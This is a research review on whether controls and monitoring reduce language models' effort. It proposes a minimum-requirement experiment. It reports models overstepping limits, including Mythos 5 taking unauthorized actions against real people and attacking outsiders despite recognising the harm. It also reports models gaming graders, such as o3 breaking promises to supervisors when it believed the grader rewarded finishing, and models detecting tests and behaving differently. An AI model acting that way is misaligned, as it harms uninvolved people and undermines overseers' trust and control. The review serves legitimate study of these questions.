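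Differences between models support the same conclusion. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation depends on the provider and the model generation. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) describes a collapse in trusting behavior among the newer GPT models of the time. According to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models tend to free-ride in games where players contribute to a common pool, while the older Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as people do. Fable 5's behavior in Malenfant's experiment shows that not all newer models are more selfish.

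### Has the model read the experiment?

A model may also behave as people did in an experiment because its training data described the experiment. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this by changing payoffs so that the best choice differed from the published behavior. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other rejects the offer, both normally get nothing. Bin Tareaf instead gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so the best response was to reject any offer below 40. Of twelve models, only one set the correct threshold, and it was the only one trained for reasoning. Another began to reject low offers only after the payoffs changed, but it used the threshold typical of people.

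These were open-weight models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Yao and colleagues ran a similar check on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In some games they set the option price below what the unadapted product was worth, so the buyer would buy it either way and adapting it wasted money. A model applying only the memorized rule that options protect investment would still have adapted the product, but none of the 48 sellers did.

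This is good evidence that leading models can follow unfamiliar payoffs, but a hidden cost of control is harder to test for. Payoffs do not explain why Falk and Kosfeld's agents gave less when controlled, so changing the payoffs cannot show whether a model is reacting to control or repeating their result. Changing the story can help. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) compares textbook versions of psychology experiments with versions that have the same structure but invented content. If a minimum made a model give less only when it could recognize the original game, the model would probably be repeating the result from memory.

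### A minimum-requirement game for language models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the minimum-requirement game with language models. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing whether pressure reduces their effort. It added motivating phrases to the tasks of a small model, Mistral-7B. Threats of punishment raised the model's reported motivation but lowered its performance by about 2%, and offers of money had a similar effect. However, no principal had chosen these phrases over an alternative, so the model could not infer a principal's beliefs from them.

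A replication would need to vary who decides on the minimum and what that person knows. In each of the following treatments, some agents would face a minimum and others would not, and the agents would know how the decision was made.

| Who decides | Signaling predicts | Reciprocity predicts | Dislike of restriction predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A principal who has seen what ten earlier agents gave | Largest fall | Fall | Fall |
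| A principal who has seen nothing | Smaller fall or none | Same fall | Same fall |
| A coin toss | No fall | No fall | Same fall |
| A rule that binds every pair | No fall | No fall | Same fall |

In the last treatment, a rule would require the minimum in half of the games and forbid it in the other half. Every version would mention the number 10, so that merely seeing the number could not explain a fall in gifts. If gifts fell in all four treatments, the reason would still be unclear. The model might dislike restriction, or it might take a minimum, whoever set it, as a hint about how much is enough.

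Informed principals would have to restrict more often after seeing low gifts, or their choice would reveal nothing. Given Kirshner and colleagues' result, using human principals would be safer than assuming that models will sometimes leave the agent free.

Researchers can put fresh copies of the same model into each treatment, so they do not need the strategy method. They can then calculate the hidden cost from averages. Suppose half the copies give 0 and half give 30 when there is no minimum. Raising the zeros to a minimum of 10 would make the average 20. If copies that face the minimum give 15 on average, the hidden cost is 5 points of effort.

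Other copies should answer questions about beliefs. *Engineering Simplicity* found that prompting models to reason about what others believe consistently made their play worse, so asking the same copy both questions could distort its gift. The researchers could give these copies the earlier example of equally common pessimists and optimists, who restrict 80% and 20% of the time, so that the right estimate after a restriction is 80%, or odds of four to one. A common way to measure departures from Bayes' rule, which the economist David Grether introduced, raises the ratio of the two rates to a power:

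odds after a restriction = odds before × (80/20)^b

A model that follows Bayes' rule has b = 1. A model that answers 67%, or odds of two to one, has b = 0.5, which means it gives the restriction half the weight that Bayes' rule does. A model that answers 50% has b = 0, because the restriction did not change its estimate.

The wording of prompts needs as much care as the treatments. Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order of two listed actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A thousand answers to a single prompt could therefore give a precise estimate of an effect that is specific to that prompt. Yao and colleagues avoided this by writing 96 scenarios from 32 lines of business and checking whether each result held across them. A replication could do the same and include the original game as one of the scenarios, to reveal any effect of the model's memory of that game.

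Researchers should first find models that give well above 10 points when there is no minimum. A model like GPT-5.6 Sol might give 0 without a minimum and 10 with one, as a selfish agent would, and its choices would then not show how it interprets control. Researchers should also repeat the test with real work, such as finding more errors in a document than required, because a model can't buy anything with points.

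## Could a language model read suspicion into its constraints, and would it matter to it?

A company that deploys a language model may instruct it to avoid certain topics, block some of its actions or have a second program read everything it writes. As in a workplace, what these measures reveal can lower effort only if the company, as principal, knows something the model does not, the company's choice of measures depends on it, and the model cares about it.

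The principal probably knows something about the model that the model doesn't. Her engineers may have watched it in thousands of tests, and a copy that starts a new conversation remembers none of them. She may therefore know better than the model how often it cuts corners.

It is less clear that the developer's constraints depend on what she knows, because developers tend to constrain every model they release. If 95% of developers who distrust a model monitor it, and 90% of those who trust it do too, learning that it is monitored should raise a model's estimate that its developer distrusts it from 50% to only 51%. A rule that a company imposes on only one of its models would be more informative.

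A model that reasons correctly should therefore find little suspicion in ordinary constraints. But models may not reason correctly about what other people believe.

### Working out what someone else believes

Researchers test this ability with stories in which the characters see different things. "Where does Amy think the cake is?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Amy think Ben thinks it is?" is a second-order question. What a model's principal expects of it is a first-order question, though economists call the model's answer a second-order belief because they count the model's own belief as well as the principal's. Whether the principal thinks the model would take a new rule as an insult is a second-order question.

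Many tests of nested beliefs are easier than they look. If four people all watch someone move a cake, a model needs only one fact, the cake's new location, to work out where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is. You, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Belief Nesting* that only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in one older benchmark depended on four separate events. They wrote 1,000 questions without this shortcut and tested four models on them.

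| Model | First order | Second order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 14.5% |

Asking GPT-6 Sol to reason step by step made little difference to its first- and second-order scores. People also found the questions hard and answered 33.3% correctly across all orders, though they could not reread the stories.

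A leading model can therefore usually work out what one other person believes, at least when a story describes who saw what. A restriction comes with no such description, so the model has to guess which principals would impose it and how often. These questions do not test whether it can do that.

### Recognizing a test

Researchers know more about the related question of whether models can tell that they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than that company's older ones.

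A model's internal activity can also reflect the difference between test prompts and ordinary ones without the model mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it examined, a simple statistical classifier could use this activity to separate the two kinds of prompt, with a score above 0.7.

Li and colleagues distinguish this ability from the tendency to wonder about tests while working. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, shows how much the two can differ. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in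 AISI's incident* (2026), which summarizes its inquiry into how alignment failures contributed. Alignment here means that a model reliably acts as intended, including staying within the limits it has been given.

The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes a follow-up in which eight models faced 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs. While working, it raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it mentioned alignment in 45% of its answers.

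Newer Anthropic models suspected a test much more often and attacked much less. Mythos 5.1 attacked in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether these models are better aligned or only better at noticing tests. The news site XenoSpectrum reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this.

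A model that notices it is being tested learns little about whether its developers trust it, because developers test the models they trust as well as the ones they doubt. It may instead draw conclusions about the consequences of its actions, which can make it behave better or worse. A model that suspects an alignment test has a reason to behave well, while one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may conclude that it can do no harm. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, and it attacked in 32%.

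### From conclusion to action

A model can also reach a conclusion and not act on it. Järviniemi and colleagues showed this by editing the summary Mythos 5 used as a record of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either asked the model about the target or let it continue its work with a simulated internet.

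After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

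Asking a model whether its principal distrusts it is therefore a poor way to find out whether distrust affects its work, because the model might say that a rule shows suspicion and still work as hard as before. The results also suggest that a plain prohibition can change a model's behavior far more than evidence that points to the same conclusion. If that holds more widely, control could have a large direct effect on models even where it has little effect through what they infer from it.

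### Working for the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that a model's beliefs about its evaluator can change its behavior. The paper studies reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which an automated grader scores a model's answers and high-scoring answers become more likely. A model might learn from this to do what its developers intend or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

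To separate them, the researchers changed what models believed. They did not state the grader's wishes in the prompt, because a capable model might take that for a test. In their examples, models treated a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with the users or the developer instead. The examples are handpicked, but they show that a model can look for a motive behind what someone tells it.

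Højmark and colleagues instead trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing the task. The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in reinforcement learning, without safety training.

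| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 for the late version and about 2 for the early version.

Giving the two parties opposite wishes prevents a model from inferring one party's wishes from the other's, which models can evidently do. In an earlier attempt, the researchers described only one party's wishes at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership then adopted a coding style that, in the documents, only European law required, because it reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law.

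Similar tests with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, showed the same trend. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law, but its choices among those three changed comparatively little, so it did not simply become more attentive to everyone's wishes. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average effect of beliefs about the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

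The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Even so, these results are good evidence that what an evaluator wants matters to some models, at least in the sense that it changes what they do.

### Guilt, esteem or reward

Caring about reward is different from the motives in the economic models. Suppose a company asks a language model to find errors in a long document. A guilt-averse model would try to find as many as the company expects, while a reward-seeking model would try to find as many as it gets credit for.

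| | Guilt-averse model finds | Reward-seeking model finds |
|---|---|---|
| Company expects 10 errors and gives credit for up to 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Company expects 30 errors and gives credit for up to 10 | 30 | 10 |

Højmark and colleagues varied what the grader rewards, so their results do not show guilt. The same method could test for guilt if the invented documents described what evaluators expect and left the rewards unchanged.

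Reward-seeking comes closer to a wish for esteem. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example to avoid being modified. Only the first resembles an agent who values his principal's good opinion, and their measure cannot distinguish the two because both try to please the grader whenever there is one. Ellingsen and Johannesson's agent also cares less about the opinion of a principal who controls him, whereas a model that wants every grader's approval would not care less about a controlling grader's. A test for esteem in Ellingsen and Johannesson's sense would have to vary the grader's character while keeping the rewards the same.

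A reward-seeking model could still show a hidden cost of control, for a different reason. If the company requires the model to find at least 10 errors, it may infer that the grader checks for 10 and stop there, when it might have found 25 if told only to be thorough. The requirement lowers effort because the model learns something about the grading from it, even though it learns nothing about trust. Telling the model that the company trusts it would not help, but telling it that finding more errors earns credit would.

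### Describing one's own habits

Self-signaling requires an agent that judges its own character by its actions. Models can at least describe their own habits. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a narrow behavior, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code, without ever naming the tendency. The models could then describe it, and one that had learned to write insecure code reported that its code was insecure. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) is a follow-up study of when this ability appears.

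Models may know things about themselves that an observer would miss. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behavior did so more accurately than other models trained on the same data about that behavior. A model with such knowledge would learn less from its own acts than the agent in self-signaling theory does, so a rule that made those acts less informative would matter less to it. A model could also describe its habits accurately without wanting to think well of itself.

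The closest parallel to self-signaling within a conversation is in *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. The model rated his leadership 1.5 points higher after a favorable essay than after an unfavorable one, according to Harvard's account of the study, *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025). The shift was larger when the researchers gave the model an apparent choice of which essay to write.

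Self-signaling theory predicts this, because a chosen act is better evidence of one's views than a required one. Lehr and colleagues caution that the process behind the result may differ from the human one. The study measured opinions rather than effort, so it does not show that a model puts less effort into required work.

### The reason given during training

A training technique called inoculation prompting provides another parallel. Developers sometimes have to train a model on examples that contain something they do not want it to learn, so they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behavior. Afterwards the model shows less of that behavior when nobody asks for it.

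*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a test in which training rewarded answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it would have with ordinary prompts, but hardly any briefer.

Another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) studied a more serious case, in which training on insecure code can make models behave badly on unrelated subjects too. It reports that the model did not do so under ordinary instructions if the training prompts had told it that it was malicious and evil. But the model had still learned the bad behavior, since telling it again that it was evil easily brought the behavior back. A later variant, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), seems to tie the behavior more tightly to its cue. In two of its tests, none of 21 ordinary prompts raised the model's danger score, on a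 scale from 0 to 1, more than 0.02 above the original model's.

A model that misbehaves because the prompt asks for it does not become worse in general. This resembles self-signaling, but it has a simpler explanation that doesn't require the model to examine its own acts or care what they show. Training changes a model until it gives the answers that score well, so if the prompt already produces those answers, there is little left to change. The test with playful and brief answers supports this explanation, because how strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training predicted how much of the trait the model would pick up.

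The same process might weaken good behavior that a model learns under announced supervision. Suppose that a model is honest 90% of the time when the prompt announces a monitor and 60% of the time when it doesn't, and that training aims for 95%. If every training prompt announces the monitor, training can add only 5 points. Suppose also that 80% of any change carries over to prompts without the announcement. (The theory behind the test assumes that this share is roughly constant.) Honesty on those prompts then rises by only 4 points, to 64%, whereas training without the announcement would have raised it to 95%.

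These numbers are invented, and honesty under supervision may not follow the same pattern as brevity. If it does, control during training has a hidden drawback even when the model infers nothing about the principal.

### What lasts beyond a conversation

Effects within a conversation and effects of training work differently and need different evidence.

| | Within a conversation | Through training |
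|---|---|---|
| What changes | The text the model has in front of it | The model itself |
| How long it lasts | Until the conversation ends, unless a memory feature carries notes forward | In every later conversation |
| How control could lower effort | The model takes a rule as a sign of distrust or of how much is enough | The model learns to work well only where it expects checks |
| Closest evidence | GPT-4o's essays | Inoculation prompting and the o3 experiment |

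An employee may worry about distrust because it threatens his promotion. A copy of a model that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next can't earn goodwill for itself, much like a stranger who plays the minimum-requirement game once. But the developer can keep every transcript, and what she learns from one copy affects how she treats the others, so the model has a reputation even if no copy remembers how it arose. A copy has a reason to protect that reputation only if it cares what happens to other copies or to later versions.

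Memory features make a model's situation more like that of a long-term employee. A company can store notes from earlier conversations and show them to the model in later ones, so evidence of distrust can build up. In the earlier example, one restriction raised an agent's estimate of the chance that his principal is a pessimist from 50% to 80%. Three independent restrictions would raise it to 98%. But notes may affect a model's conclusions more than its actions. The edited summaries in the experiment with Mythos 5 worked much like such notes, and they changed its answers long before its actions.

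Later training can strengthen or remove a reaction to control. If a developer marks down halfhearted work when scoring transcripts, the next version will show less of it, whatever that version infers about the developer. What people publish about how they treat AI systems may also end up in new models' training data. The o3 experiment showed that reading invented documents about an authority's wishes can change what a model does, although ordinary news would make up a far smaller share of a model's training than those documents did.

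### Imitating people who feel distrusted

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about employees who sulk under a suspicious boss. A model might therefore follow a description of close supervision with careless work because such stories often go that way. It could do this without working out what anyone believes or minding being distrusted. The result with GPT-4o may have a similar origin, since Lehr and colleagues based their study on human experiments that are standard material in introductory psychology courses.

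Imitation can cost the principal just as much as a real inference. If a model reads a contract less carefully because of how she supervises it, it misses the same clauses either way. But the two would respond differently to changes in the situation:

| Change | If the model infers distrust | If the model imitates people |
|---|---|---|
| A law imposes the rule, and the model knows this | The loss disappears | The loss may remain if the prompt still sounds suspicious |
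| The principal words the same rule more warmly | Little changes, unless the wording is good evidence of trust | The loss shrinks |
| The rule appears in an unfamiliar setting | The loss remains if the rule is equally informative | The loss shrinks, because fewer stories resemble it |

If a model infers distrust from its principal's rules, she should therefore change what those rules reveal, for example by applying them to everyone. If the model only imitates people, she may do better to rewrite the prompt.

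Imitation cannot easily explain the experiment with o3. The invented documents described what the grader and others wanted but never showed a model acting on it, so they contained no behavior to copy. But that experiment was about rewards, and a model could reason about rewards and still imitate people's reactions to distrust.

Language models show little sign of a consistent human-like reaction to tone. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found that being polite to a model sometimes improved its answers and sometimes made them worse. Constraining its answers also had mixed effects. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that performance sometimes improved after threats, but the prompts with threats were also longer and more complex, which may explain the improvement. A model that copied resentful employees should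 have done worse more regularly. But these studies measured how well models answered set questions, and a resentful employee may still answer those correctly while no longer doing anything extra.

After models learn from human writing, developers also train them to be helpful, which should suppress any tendency to imitate people who sulk when they are restricted. This training works best on effort that graders can measure. It may do much less for care that graders don't check, and a principal would also be slowest to notice if control reduced that care.
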